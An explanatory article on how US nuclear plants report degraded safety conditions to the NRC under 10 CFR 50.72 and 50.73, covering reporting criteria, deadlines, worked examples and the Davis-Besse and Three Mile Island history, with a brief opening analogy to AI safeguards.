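# How US nuclear plants report degraded safety conditions, and what this suggests for AI safeguards

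## Safety barriers at a nuclear plant and the reports the regulator requires

The operator of a US nuclear power plant must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plant, when a safety barrier has seriously deteriorated or a safety function could have failed, even if no radioactive material escapes and nobody gets hurt. The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.72 requires prompt notification, usually by telephone, and 10 CFR 50.73 requires a later written report. Both took their modern form after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also depend on safeguards, such as filters against misuse, that can weaken without anyone being harmed. The nuclear rules are a long-running example of how a regulator can learn of such weaknesses early.

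### The three barriers

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments, called fission products, are highly radioactive, and much of a plant's safety design serves to keep them away from people. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (2013), the staff's guidance on what plants must report, lists three physical barriers: the fuel cladding, the pressure boundary of the reactor coolant system, and the containment.

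Cladding is the thin-walled metal tube around the fuel. It keeps the coolant from corroding the fuel and keeps fission products out of the coolant, according to the NRC's *Full-Text Glossary*. The coolant boundary consists of the reactor vessel, pipes and other parts that hold the pressurized water flowing through the core. If some cladding leaks, the contaminated water stays inside this boundary. The containment is a gas-tight shell around the reactor, usually a dome of steel-reinforced concrete. In an accident, it confines fission products that would otherwise reach the atmosphere.

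All three barriers depend on cooling. Operators can stop the chain reaction quickly by inserting control rods, but the fission products in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat long after shutdown. If nothing carries this decay heat away, the fuel can overheat, the cladding can fail, and the resulting steam and pressure can strain the other two barriers. The design rules therefore treat pumps and power supplies as part of the barriers' protection. Criterion 17 in the Code of Federal Regulations requires electric power systems with enough capacity to keep the fuel and the coolant boundary within their design limits, cool the core and preserve the containment.

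### Backup trains and the single-failure criterion

Suppose a pressurized-water reactor is running at full power. The water that passes through the core stays in a closed loop and gives up its heat in steam generators, where a separate supply of water boils into steam that drives the turbine. If the normal supply to the steam generators stops, a backup supply, called auxiliary feedwater, takes over and removes the decay heat. The auxiliary feedwater system in this example has two trains, A and B. A train is a set of equipment (here a pump with its valves, piping and power) that can perform the safety function without the other train. During a routine test, the operators try to start the pump in train A, and it does not start. The pump is not needed at that moment, and the reactor continues to run.

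The plant has a second train because of the single-failure criterion, which is defined in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. The definition, paraphrased here from lecture notes by MIT's Department of Nuclear Science and Engineering, covers fluid and electric systems. A system meets the criterion if it can still perform its safety function after any one active component, such as a pump, fails while the passive components work, and after any one passive component, such as a pipe, fails while the active components work. If train A has failed and train B is working, the plant can still remove decay heat but has no allowance left for another failure.

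This redundancy is part of a broader approach called defense in depth, in which designers use several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. In one of the many descriptions the NRC has collected, the overlapping layers compensate for a failure or correct it before it harms anyone. Most failures in a plant that works as designed therefore cause no harm. If the regulator required reports only after harm occurred, it would learn of very few failures, and it might not discover that train A had been out of service for months until train B failed too.

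### What the licence assumes

The design basis is the set of functions that the plant's equipment must perform, and the limits it must meet, under the plant's licence. It includes natural events such as earthquakes and floods, and design-basis accidents, which are postulated accidents that the plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. Some accident sequences fall outside it because the designers judged them too unlikely to consider in full. For the auxiliary feedwater system, the design basis would include removing decay heat after the normal water supply fails, even with one component out of action.

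Technical specifications turn these assumptions into daily operating limits. They are part of the licence and set out which equipment must work, how often the licensee (the company holding the licence) must test it, and how long the plant may run while some of it is unavailable. This last limit, the allowed outage time, depends on the equipment's safety significance. In one example from the NRC guidelines, a standby component has an allowed outage time of 7 days, after which the licensee has 8 hours to shut the plant down. If those limits applied to train A, the operators could keep the reactor at full power for a week while mechanics repaired the pump.

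The licence therefore tolerates a dead train for a short time, which makes it necessary to keep four things apart:

- An equipment failure occurs when a component does not work. The pump in train A has failed in this sense, and the plant may still be within its licence.
- A condition can leave the plant with less protection than the licence assumes. Train A would create one by staying dead for a month against a limit of a week. Nothing needs to break, either. In another of the NRC's examples, a licensee finds that a panel on an emergency diesel generator has lacked earthquake restraints since construction. The generator might start perfectly on any ordinary day, but the licensee cannot count on it after the earthquake that the plant must be able to survive.
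- An accident is an event, such as a broken coolant pipe, that endangers the core and puts the safety systems to use.
- A release occurs when radioactive material leaves the plant. It can happen without an accident, through a discharge of contaminated water for example, and an accident can damage the core while the containment holds most of the material in.

Accidents and large releases tend to be obvious even without a report. But a pump that would not have started in a month when nobody needed it leaves almost no evidence outside the plant unless the licensee reports it.

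### The telephone call and the written report

The prompt report, or event notification, goes to the NRC Operations Center within one, four or eight hours for most events. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives two purposes for it. The NRC may have to act at once to protect the public, or it may need accurate information quickly because the public is worried.

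The written report, or licensee event report (LER), is for learning. *Licensee event report system* (section 50.73 of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires the licensee to submit it within 60 days of discovering the event. The requirement generally covers events up to three years before discovery, so a licensee that finds evidence today of a fault that ended two years ago must still report it. It applies whether the reactor was running or shut down, and no matter how minor the component that started the event.

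An LER on train A would have to explain the event clearly enough for an engineer who knows nuclear plants, but not this one, to understand it fully. It would give how the licensee found the failure, its cause if known, the manufacturer and model of the pump, and an estimate of how long the train took to return to service. The licensee must assess the safety consequences, including which other equipment could have done the same job. The report must also describe corrective action, refer to earlier similar events at the plant, and name someone the NRC can call with questions.

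The two reports overlap only partly. A planned news release about a safety matter can require only a telephone notification, while a breach of the technical specifications can require only an LER. The NRC manual describes such breaches as the most common events in the LER-only group. The rules may soon change, because in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations that would update the reporting of nonemergency events (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

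### What triggers a written report

The table below summarizes the criteria in 10 CFR 50.73 as of July 2026. "Harm" here means an injury or a release of radioactive material, not damage to the plant's own equipment.

| Criterion | Paragraph of 50.73(a)(2) | Is actual harm necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| The licensee completes a shutdown that the technical specifications require | (i)(A) | No |
| The plant operates in a way, or is in a condition, that the technical specifications prohibit | (i)(B) | No |
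| The licensee departs from the technical specifications in an emergency, as a separate rule allows | (i)(C) | No |
| The plant or a principal safety barrier is in a seriously degraded condition, or an unanalyzed condition significantly degrades safety | (ii) | No |
| An external or internal event, such as a flood or fire, poses an actual threat to plant safety or significantly hampers staff in safety duties | (iii) and (x) | No, but the threat or hindrance must be real |
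| Certain safety systems start, automatically or by hand, outside a planned sequence | (iv) | No |
| An event or condition could have prevented a safety function | (v) | No |
| One cause disables trains in several systems, or two trains in one system | (vii) | No |
| A release exceeds 20 times the applicable concentration limit, averaged over an hour | (viii) | Yes, a release |
| One cause could have prevented a safety function in trains of different systems | (ix) | No |

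Only one criterion in the table requires a radioactive release to have occurred, and it depends on a measured concentration, whether or not anyone was harmed. The criterion for fires and similar events is the closest to an ordinary accident-reporting rule, but a threat is enough to meet it. The other criteria concern the state of the plant or the demands on its safety systems. "Seriously degraded" has a narrower meaning than a casual reader might expect, and the criterion for functions that "could have" failed has long been disputed.

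Whether the licensee must file an LER for train A depends on what it learns about the fault. Suppose the operators ran the test on schedule, found the dead pump, and fixed it within the 7 days. The NRC guidelines allow the licensee to assume the fault arose at the time of the test, unless firm evidence points to an earlier date. On that assumption, the licensee does not have to file an LER for a breach of the technical specifications. If the test was late, the licensee should assume the fault dates from the day the test was due, again barring firm evidence otherwise. The NRC adopted these assumptions to keep routine findings out of the reporting system while still capturing faults that may have outlasted their time limit.

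Now suppose, as in the NRC's own example of a standby component, that a review shows the mechanics assembled the pump wrongly 30 days earlier, and that the check after their work was too weak to expose the mistake. The train was inoperable for all 30 days, longer than the 7 days and 8 hours that the technical specifications permitted, so the licensee must submit an LER. This is required even if the operators didn't know of the fault until the test and repaired it immediately. The time allowed for repair starts when the operators find the fault, but whether the plant breached its limits depends on how long the equipment had been unable to do its job.

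A licensee can keep to its test schedule and still have to file a report. In another example from the guidelines, staff take charcoal samples from the two filter trains that clean the control room's air and send them to a laboratory. The results arrive on day 20 and show that one filter does not meet its limit. The plant was allowed to run with that filter out of limits for only 7 days, plus 6 hours to shut down, so it had been in a prohibited condition for almost two weeks by the time the results arrived.

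The case is more serious if the same fault affects train B. Suppose the pump in train A seized because it contained the wrong lubricant, and mechanics find the same lubricant when they open the pump in train B. Train B had not failed, because it had not been needed. The NRC still considers it reasonable to assume that the second pump would have seized too, so the system could have failed to perform its safety function and the licensee must report it. The single-failure criterion gave no protection, because one mistake had affected both trains. Several rows of the table are meant to catch such common causes, which redundancy alone cannot protect against.

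A repair that takes too long can also require a report. In a case from the guidelines, a battery charger failed a test, and the technical specifications allowed two hours to restore it. The operators missed the limit and began shutting down the reactor. Power had fallen to 96 per cent when the charger returned to service, and they stopped the shutdown. The licensee had to telephone the NRC because a required shutdown had begun, but it did not have to file an LER under the shutdown criterion because the shutdown was not completed.

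These examples come from staff guidance, which does not bind licensees as the regulation does. Hard cases also leave room for engineering judgment, so a table of criteria can make the duty look more mechanical than it is. That judgment can be a full written analysis or one qualified person's opinion. Two competent engineers might disagree, for example, about whether a faulty procedure that damaged one pump would have gone on to damage the other.

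### How the NRC uses the reports

The most urgent use of these reports is emergency response. A duty officer at the Operations Center has to judge from the telephone call whether the reactor is safe and likely to stay so, and whether the NRC should send help or alert other agencies. Most calls lead to neither, according to the NRC manual. A call about both train A and train B would still need immediate attention, because the plant might have no working auxiliary feedwater if the normal supply stopped that afternoon.

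LERs support slower work, in which technical experts at NRC headquarters look for significant weaknesses in design, operation or equipment, and the inspectors stationed at each plant follow up every report. A fault at one plant may exist at others that use the same pump or maintenance procedure, so it is useful for the report to include the manufacturer and model number. When the NRC finds a problem that could affect many plants, it can send a notice to the whole industry. Analysts also look for trends that a single licensee may see too few failures to recognise, such as a type of valve that fails more often as it ages.

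The reports also help the NRC find precursors, which are events or conditions that raised the calculated chance of damage to the reactor core above a set threshold. For train A, an analyst would want to know how long the pump was unavailable, whether train B would have worked, and what else could have removed the heat. A month without one train may add little risk at a plant with several other ways to cool the core, but much more at a plant with few. The analyst can assess this risk before an accident happens if the licensee has reported the month in which the pump would not have started.

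## Missed warnings, Three Mile Island and the new reporting rules, 1977 to 1983

US licensees already filed written event reports in the 1970s, but no single regulation defined what belonged in them. Each plant's technical specifications had a reporting section with its own list of "reportable occurrences", which generally followed an NRC guide. The more serious occurrences required a telephone call within 24 hours and a written report within two weeks. The rest required a written report within 30 days. *Federal Register Notice Publication* (Heltemes, 1983) submitted for printing the rule that replaced these sections. The rule's stated purpose was to create one set of requirements for all operating plants.

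Because the reporting duty was tied to each plant's own limits, the same pump failure could be reportable at one plant and not at another. Plants also used different terms. The NRC first drafted one of its new criteria around "action statements", the instructions for operators when equipment falls outside a limit, but had to reword it because some plants' specifications contained nothing under that title. The NRC also insisted on a common naming scheme for systems and components, despite objections from many licensees, because analysts could not otherwise compare reports from different plants.

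The old system also required reports on many trivial problems. Under the 30-day category, the licensee in the earlier example would have had to file a report on train A even if mechanics had fixed the pump the same afternoon. NRC staff screened about 4,500 LERs by hand in 1982, according to the agency's 1983 guidance on section 50.73 of the Code of Federal Regulations. That is roughly one a week from every operating reactor.

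### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, where workers found severe corrosion of the reactor vessel head in 2002, is a pressurized-water reactor on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) supplied the reactor, as it did at Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977 the plant was running at about 9 per cent of full power when a false signal partly triggered a system that guards against broken steam and feedwater pipes, and feedwater stopped flowing to a steam generator.

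With less heat leaving through the steam generators, the reactor coolant warmed and expanded. Its pressure rose until a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water with steam above it that keeps the coolant system at the right pressure. The valve should have closed once the pressure dropped, but it stuck open because its control circuit lacked a relay, as a later NRC study of precursors recorded. Coolant kept escaping through the valve, so the plant now had a small loss-of-coolant accident.

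Emergency high pressure injection pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. But the gauge on the pressurizer showed its water level rising. The operators concluded that the system had too much water and shut the injection off.

Operators normally used the water level in the pressurizer to judge whether the whole system was full. The gauge showed that level correctly, but in this kind of leak, with the hole at the top of the pressurizer, the level rose while the total amount of water fell. Water boils at a lower temperature when its pressure falls, so as coolant escaped through the valve, steam began to form elsewhere in the system and pushed water up into the pressurizer.

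The crew took about 20 minutes to realise that the relief valve was open, and then closed a second valve, the block valve, to stop the leak. The core was not damaged. A reactor at such low power produces little decay heat, so the crew had time to correct their mistake. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, later compared the event with the Three Mile Island accident in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The two events began in almost exactly the same way.

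### Who understood the warning

The licensee, Toledo Edison, reported the event to the NRC in less than two weeks, in an LER dated 7 October 1977. B&W sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to investigate. The operators' decision to stop injection troubled him more than the valve did, and in November he suggested that B&W give its customers guidance on when they could safely stop it. A colleague replied that the operators had acted correctly.

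In February 1978, Bert Dunn, who managed B&W's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a memorandum about the mistake. According to *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, Dunn warned that only luck had kept the mistake from causing a serious accident, and he urged the company in the strongest terms to send operators clear instructions. B&W staff who dealt with customers worried that the proposed instructions could lead operators to overfill the system. The disagreement passed from one department to another for the rest of the year, and 13 months after Dunn wrote, B&W still had not sent the instructions.

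Others independently reached similar conclusions. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal power producer, studied small leaks in B&W reactors and warned that the pressurizer level could mislead operators. His analysis reached B&W and the NRC in 1978. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who covered Davis-Besse, kept pressing his concerns about the plant inside the agency and finally met two NRC commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident at Three Mile Island began.

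### The same sequence at Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March, the plant's second reactor was running at 97 per cent power when the pumps feeding its steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the compressed air that worked some nearby valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before, and the licensee, Metropolitan Edison, had not corrected it. As at Davis-Besse, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but the relief valve did not close again. A light on the control panel showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut.

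The auxiliary feedwater pumps started but could not deliver water, because a valve stood closed on each of their two lines. An April 1979 NRC bulletin listed both trains as out of service when the accident began. Staff had closed the valves two days earlier for a test and perhaps never reopened them, although investigators could not rule out a later mistake. An operator found and opened them after eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted the crew from the open relief valve.

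High pressure injection came on after two minutes, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The pressurizer level was rising, and about two and a half minutes later an operator stopped one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He had been trained to keep the system from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because its pressure then becomes hard to control. The reactor had no gauge for the water level over the core. The NRC explains in its background page on the accident that designers had seen no need for one because the vessel was always full in normal operation.

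The operators missed another clue because they had grown used to an old defect. Water escaping through the relief valve heats the drain pipe below it, and a plant procedure called for closing the block valve if the pipe reached 130°F. But the relief valve or one of its neighbours had been leaking slightly, and the shift supervisor remembered readings of just over 200°F from before the accident. When the temperature reached as much as 285°F during the accident, the crew attributed it to leftover heat. The slight leak had done no harm itself, but because of it the operators had learned to disregard the reading that would have shown them the valve was open.

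The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity. By around 6:00 a.m., some of the fuel cladding had ruptured. When the operators closed the block valve at 6:22, the water had already dropped below the top of the core. They did not restore strong water injection for almost another hour. At 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been uncovered.

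Managers declared a site emergency shortly before 7:00, and staff phoned the NRC's regional office in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania. They reached an answering service, which called the homes of the duty officer and the deputy director, but both were on their way to work. The NRC learned of the accident when the office opened at 7:45. By then the plant had declared a general emergency, the highest level.

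An earlier call to the NRC might have helped, but probably not by itself. If the plant had been required to call within an hour of the reactor's shutdown, the NRC would have heard by about 5:00, roughly an hour before the first signs of ruptured cladding. That would have left time for someone outside the control room to ask about the block valve, as B&W's representative at the site recalled doing in a conference call at about 6:00. But at 5:00 the staff would have described a routine shutdown with some puzzling readings, and a duty officer who had never heard of the Davis-Besse event would have had little more reason than the staff had to suspect the relief valve.

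### What the inquiries found about operating experience

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter set up the President's Commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. It pointed to poor training, procedures that could be read as calling for the wrong action, and the failure to pass on the lessons of earlier accidents.

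The commissioners found that the NRC had collected an enormous amount of information about plant operations but had no systematic method of searching it for signs of danger. They said "closure" was missing, because engineers raised important safety questions and sometimes studied them, but nobody carried the work through to a decision or made sure that the answer reached the people who needed it. Dunn's memorandum is a clear example.

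The NRC commissioned its own inquiry from an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, whose group reported in January 1980. The group's report was at least as harsh, and concluded that the agency and the industry had done almost nothing to evaluate the operation of existing reactors systematically. Later that year, the congressional watchdog, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), compared eight investigations. According to GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

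The Kemeny Commission offered an explanation for the missed warnings. Designers and regulators had concentrated on the largest accident they could imagine, the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, and assumed that a plant able to survive it could handle anything smaller. Safety systems must respond to a large break automatically within seconds, but a small leak develops slowly, and the response depends on people understanding what is happening. A reviewer focused on large breaks would probably have seen a stuck valve at 9 per cent power, which the crew closed after 20 minutes, as a maintenance problem.

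This history suggests that better reporting would not have prevented the accident. The 1977 event was reportable, the licensee reported it promptly, and the NRC had the report for almost 18 months. The supplier had also investigated the event, and at least two of its engineers understood the danger. The main failure came afterwards, in analysing the event and telling other plants about it. A longer list of reportable events would have added more reports to those that nobody was reading properly.

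The information collected also had flaws. The later NRC precursor study lists the component involved in the event as a valve and the cause as a missing relay. Both are correct, but an analyst sorting events this way would have filed this one under faulty valves, although its more important lesson was that trained operators had turned off the emergency cooling during a leak. Instructions from B&W might not have worked, since they would have had to overcome years of training against letting the system go solid, at 4 a.m., with more than a hundred alarms going off. Even so, a crew that knew the pressurizer level could rise during a leak would have had a much better chance.

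### Direct lines and new offices

The NRC dealt with the telephone problem first. Within weeks of the accident, it issued bulletins telling licensees to call within one hour if a reactor was not in a controlled or expected condition, and to keep the line open afterwards. During 1979 it had direct telephone lines installed between the plants and its Operations Center, so a call no longer depended on a regional office being open.

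On 29 February 1980 the NRC made the one-hour call a regulation, the first version of 10 CFR 50.72, without the usual period for public comment. The rule covered 12 kinds of event. Some were plainly urgent, such as any event that set off the plant's emergency plan. The list also included any start of the main safety systems, any serious injury that sent a worker to an outside hospital, and strikes by operators or guards.

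The agency created the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data in 1979 for the slower work of learning from events, and kept it separate from the staff who licensed and inspected plants. Michelson, whose warning about the pressurizer level had gone unheeded, became its first director. A committee of outside experts that advises the NRC on reactor safety completed a review of the LERs from 1976 to 1978, which appeared in September 1979. The NRC enclosed that review in a May 1980 letter to a member of the public who had asked about nuclear accidents before Three Mile Island.

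The companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO inspects its members' plants and sets training standards, and it soon began to screen event reports and circulate the lessons. This gave an operator in Pennsylvania a regular way to learn about a mistake in Ohio, which had been lacking when the 1977 warning was missed.

### Why the NRC rewrote the rules in 1983

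The NRC still needed better information for its analysts, and its first plan was much more ambitious than the rule it eventually adopted. A voluntary database, the Nuclear Plant Reliability Data system, collected failure records for individual components, but few companies took part fully. In January 1980 the NRC proposed to make it mandatory. Most of the 44 letters it received opposed the proposal. That December the NRC approved a plan to merge the database and the LERs into one mandatory system.

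In June 1981 INPO announced that it would run and pay for the database and check each company's participation during its regular audits. The NRC then dropped the combined system and limited its own rule to detailed accounts of significant events. According to the explanation that Heltemes sent for printing, the agency was relaxing its requirements because it expected companies to support the database, and it might make further rules if they did not.

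The LER rule appeared in July 1983 and a revised telephone rule in August, and both took effect on 1 January 1984. The NRC issued them together to set the same criteria at every plant, to remove overlaps and inconsistencies between the telephone call and the written report, and to make each LER detailed enough for analysts to find trends and precursors. The 1983 guidance on the regulations described a precursor, without calculating risk, as an event that could have been serious if plant conditions, people's actions or the extent of the failure had been slightly different.

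The criteria therefore depended on what an event could have led to, and the NRC did not require reports of every human error or broken part. A licensee no longer had to report the failure of a single component if other equipment in the same system could still do the job, or a repair to one train that it finished within the time allowed. A signal in one channel of a safety system was reportable only if enough channels responded to start the system. Licensees had pointed out that evacuating a room because of a small spill or radioactive dust was fairly common, and they no longer had to report this unless the evacuation seriously hampered the staff in keeping the plant safe. Sabotage and threats of violence stayed under a separate security rule, and the new telephone rule dropped strikes and ordinary injuries.

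The one criterion that depended on an actual release followed similar reasoning. The NRC set the threshold at twice the applicable concentration limit (now 20 times), lower than the threshold in its general radiation rules. It explained that a release of this size mattered more as a sign that the licensee's controls had broken down than for its effect on anyone outside the plant.

The industry objected mainly to the extra work. INPO counted an average of 55 reactor trips (sudden shutdowns) a month that would need an LER. At 100 hours per report, it estimated that the 660 extra reports a year would take 32 person-years. The NRC kept the requirement. It replied that licensees already had to investigate trips internally, so writing each report would take much less than 100 hours, and that the reports it was eliminating would offset the extra work. It also argued that frequent demands on safety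 systems were significant even when the systems worked. It gave way on timing, allowing 30 days for the written report after considering a limit of 15.

The new rule also changed what a report had to contain, and the changes closely matched the failures of 1977 and 1979. The licensee had to describe the event from the operators' point of view, including what they saw and what they misunderstood. For each human error, it had to say whether someone had failed to recognise the actual state of the plant or had made a mistake in following a procedure. It also had to consider whether the event would have been worse under other reasonable conditions. The NRC's example was an event at 15 per cent power that could equally have happened at 100 per cent, with much more serious consequences. Under this standard, Toledo Edison would have had to assess what could happen to a reactor at full power if a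 relief valve stuck and injection ended early.

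## The telephone call to the NRC Operations Center, 1984 to today

The telephone rule that took effect in 1984 makes the licensee responsible for reporting, without naming a particular person. In an emergency, the shift supervisor classifies the event, and the NRC expects each shift to have enough knowledgeable staff to help with this without distracting anyone from running the reactor. The caller must understand the event. Since 1983, the NRC's policy has been that a licensee in doubt about whether to report should do so.

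Some plant staff have wrongly believed they didn't need to call if they had already discussed the problem with the NRC's resident inspector, or if the inspector had found it. The NRC guidelines require the call in both cases, and a fax does not replace it.

The licensee calls the NRC over the Emergency Notification System, which grew out of the direct lines of 1979. The system has telephones in the control room and in the two centres from which the licensee would manage an emergency. If it is down, the licensee must use an ordinary telephone or any other method that works. The licensee must also report a major loss of communications. In one example from the guidelines, maintenance work severed a fibre-optic cable, and the control room lost both the direct line and its commercial telephones for about 90 minutes. The site still had a microwave link to the power grid dispatcher, but the licensee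 had to report the loss because the NRC could not speak to the control room over that link.

### What happens during the call

A headquarters operations officer answers the call at any hour. The NRC records the conversation and keeps the recording for a month. A standard worksheet, Form 361, lists the questions in their usual order so that the caller can prepare. Under the guidelines, callers should avoid local jargon. To judge whether the reactor is safe, the officer asks about the plant's condition, the known causes and effects of the event, and what could happen next.

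Some of these questions go beyond what the regulation requires, and the answers can enter the public record. In November 2025, a valve in a backup cooling system did not move during a routine test. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 31, 2025* (2025) gives the licensee's account, followed by information the NRC obtained from the licensee.

The operations officer passes the report to the duty officer for the NRC region and, if necessary, to managers at headquarters. In a declared emergency, the NRC can activate its response centres. The licensee must also switch on an electronic data link to the NRC within an hour, unless the emergency is in the lowest class.

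After the first call, and for as long as the event lasts, the licensee must immediately report any worsening of conditions, the results of its evaluations, and whether its protective measures are working. It must also report any plant behaviour it does not understand, such as the kind of readings that puzzled the crew at Three Mile Island.

### The one-, four- and eight-hour deadlines

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets three time limits, which the table shows as of July 2026. The reasons come from the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), the notice that introduced the current deadlines.

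| Time limit | Events | Reason for the speed |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | The licensee declares an emergency in any of the four classes (unusual event, alert, site area emergency, general emergency) | The NRC may have to act immediately to protect the public |
| | The licensee departs from the technical specifications in an emergency, as a separate rule allows | Same |
| Four hours | The licensee begins a shutdown that the technical specifications require | The NRC may have to act reasonably promptly, for example by partly activating its response plan |
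| | Emergency cooling water enters the reactor coolant system, or should have, after a valid signal | Same |
| | The reactor trips, outside a planned sequence, while the chain reaction is running | Same |
| | The licensee plans a news release about a safety or environmental matter, or notifies another government agency | The NRC may have to respond to public concern |
| Eight hours | The plant or a principal safety barrier is seriously degraded, or an unanalyzed condition significantly degrades safety | The NRC may have to act within about a day, for example by starting a special inspection |
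| | Plant conditions cause certain safety systems to start outside a planned sequence | Same |
| | An event or condition could, at the time of discovery, have prevented a safety function | Same |
| | A radioactively contaminated person goes to an outside medical facility for treatment | Same |
| | The plant loses a major part of its ability to assess an emergency, respond off site or communicate | Same |

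These are outer limits. The licensee must call "as soon as practical", and the guidelines warn against automatically waiting until the time is nearly up. In a declared emergency, the licensee notifies state or local agencies first and calls the NRC immediately afterwards.

In the earlier example, the dead pump in train A would not require a call under the safety-function criterion as long as train B worked. If mechanics find the wrong lubricant in both pumps at 2 p.m., and the licensee immediately concludes that neither would have run, the licensee has until 10 p.m. to call. If the operators begin a shutdown at 3 p.m. because the technical specifications require it, the licensee must report the shutdown by 7 p.m.

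Before the 2000 rule took effect in January 2001, licensees had to report all of these events within either one hour or four. A seriously degraded barrier had to be reported within one hour if they found it while the reactor was running, and within four if they found it during a shutdown. The NRC wanted the deadlines to match when it would use the information. In 1999 it proposed keeping the one-hour limit for emergencies and emergency departures from the technical specifications, and allowing eight hours for everything else.

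Most of the 27 comment letters came from licensees, who generally liked the proposal's simplicity. North Carolina asked the NRC to keep the four-hour reporting deadline for radioactive releases, contaminated people sent for treatment, and events that led to a news release or a call to another agency. The state's radiation protection staff advised its decision-makers independently. In the staff's experience, it could be hard to get information from a licensee during an incident unless an NRC rule required prompt reporting.

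The NRC accepted part of this. It kept the four-hour limit for news releases and calls to other agencies, and also applied it to required shutdowns, emergency cooling and reactor trips. It moved reports of contaminated patients to the eight-hour group. It dropped the separate telephone criterion for radioactive releases, because a large release would lead the licensee to declare an emergency, and the news-release criterion would cover any others that became public.

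In *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002, Enforcement Discretion Not to Cite Certain Violations*, Pham (2026) told NRC staff not to cite licensees for violating five of the regulation's telephone requirements, including the one for safety functions but not the one for degraded barriers. The policy was to last until 23 November 2026 or until new rules removed those five requirements, whichever came first.

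### The 60-day report and faults that have ended

The 2000 rule also extended the deadline for an LER from 30 days to 60. Licensees had often needed more than a month to find the root cause of an event, and then had to amend their reports. The NRC expected the longer deadline to result in fewer amendments, but said licensees should not take longer to fix the problem itself.

The 60 days generally start when someone first notices the problem. If a technician sees it on Monday and an engineer reviews it on Thursday, the clock starts on Monday. But some faults, such as an old design error that might disable a pump only in an earthquake, need analysis before anyone can tell whether they are reportable. The guidelines allow time for this analysis, and how much depends on the fault's safety significance. The licensee must report once it no longer has a reasonable expectation that the equipment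 would work, or once significant doubts arise.

This leaves some room for delay, since a licensee that is slow to evaluate a fault may also be slow to report it. The NRC anticipated the problem in a related rule, which requires licensees to pass on any information they identify as significant for public safety. It explained that a licensee could not evade the rule by never "finding" information to be significant, because the steps it took to evaluate the information could show that it considered the information significant.

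The telephone rule is less clear about old faults, because its deadlines run from the "occurrence" of an event. One commenter asked the NRC in 1999 to write "occurrence or discovery" instead. The NRC considered this unnecessary because its guidelines already covered such cases.

The same rule introduced the three-year look-back, mainly to save licensees from searching old records. The NRC's example was an unclear procedure that left it uncertain whether the plant had ever operated in a prohibited condition. Operators' memories and three years of records would probably reveal any likely case, and the NRC did not think searching all the older records was worthwhile. Most commenters wanted a limit of two years, roughly one refuelling cycle. The NRC chose three because it tracked plants' performance indicators over three years, and it expected the extra searching to be minimal.

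The limit applies to conditions that ended more than three years before discovery. If a design flaw is still present after 20 years, its age does not excuse the licensee from reporting it. The three-year limit also does not apply when a plant exceeds a safety limit, because a separate regulation requires that report.

Suppose the licensee learns today that both auxiliary feedwater pumps were unable to run for two weeks last year, and that mechanics have since repaired them. The safety-function criterion would not require a call, because it covers only conditions that exist at the time of discovery. The licensee would still have to file an LER within 60 days. If the same thing had happened four years ago, the licensee would generally not have to report it.

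### Reading a published notification

The NRC posts new notifications on its website every working morning, along with reports from other users of radioactive material, such as hospitals. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2* (Lochbaum, 2013), a Union of Concerned Scientists guide, explained how the public could read them. The archive goes back to 1999, although Lochbaum had little success with its search tool.

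On 21 April 2026, the licensee of the Catawba plant in South Carolina reported a degraded condition at its second reactor. The NRC published the notification in its *Event Notification Report for April 22, 2026* (2026) and repeated the main fields in its *Event Notification Report for April 23, 2026* (2026). The table explains these fields.

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | 58248 | The NRC's reference for this notification, which a later LER can cite |
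| Facility, region and state | Catawba, Region 2, SC | The plant and the NRC regional office responsible for it |
| Unit and reactor type | 2, W-4-LP | The second reactor, a Westinghouse design with four coolant loops |
| NRC notified by, and HQ OPS officer | Two names | The caller and the officer who took the call |
| Event date and time | 21 April, 12:40 EDT | When the event occurred or the licensee identified the condition |
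| Notification date and time | 21 April, 15:53 ET | When the licensee called, 3 hours and 13 minutes later |
| Last update date | 21 April | When the NRC last added information |
| Emergency class | Non emergency | The licensee did not declare an emergency |
| 10 CFR section | 50.72(b)(3)(ii)(A) | The eight-hour criterion for a seriously degraded plant or barrier |

The licensee called well within the eight-hour limit. If it discovered the condition that day, its LER was due by 20 June, a Saturday, so the NRC would have accepted it on Monday 22 June.

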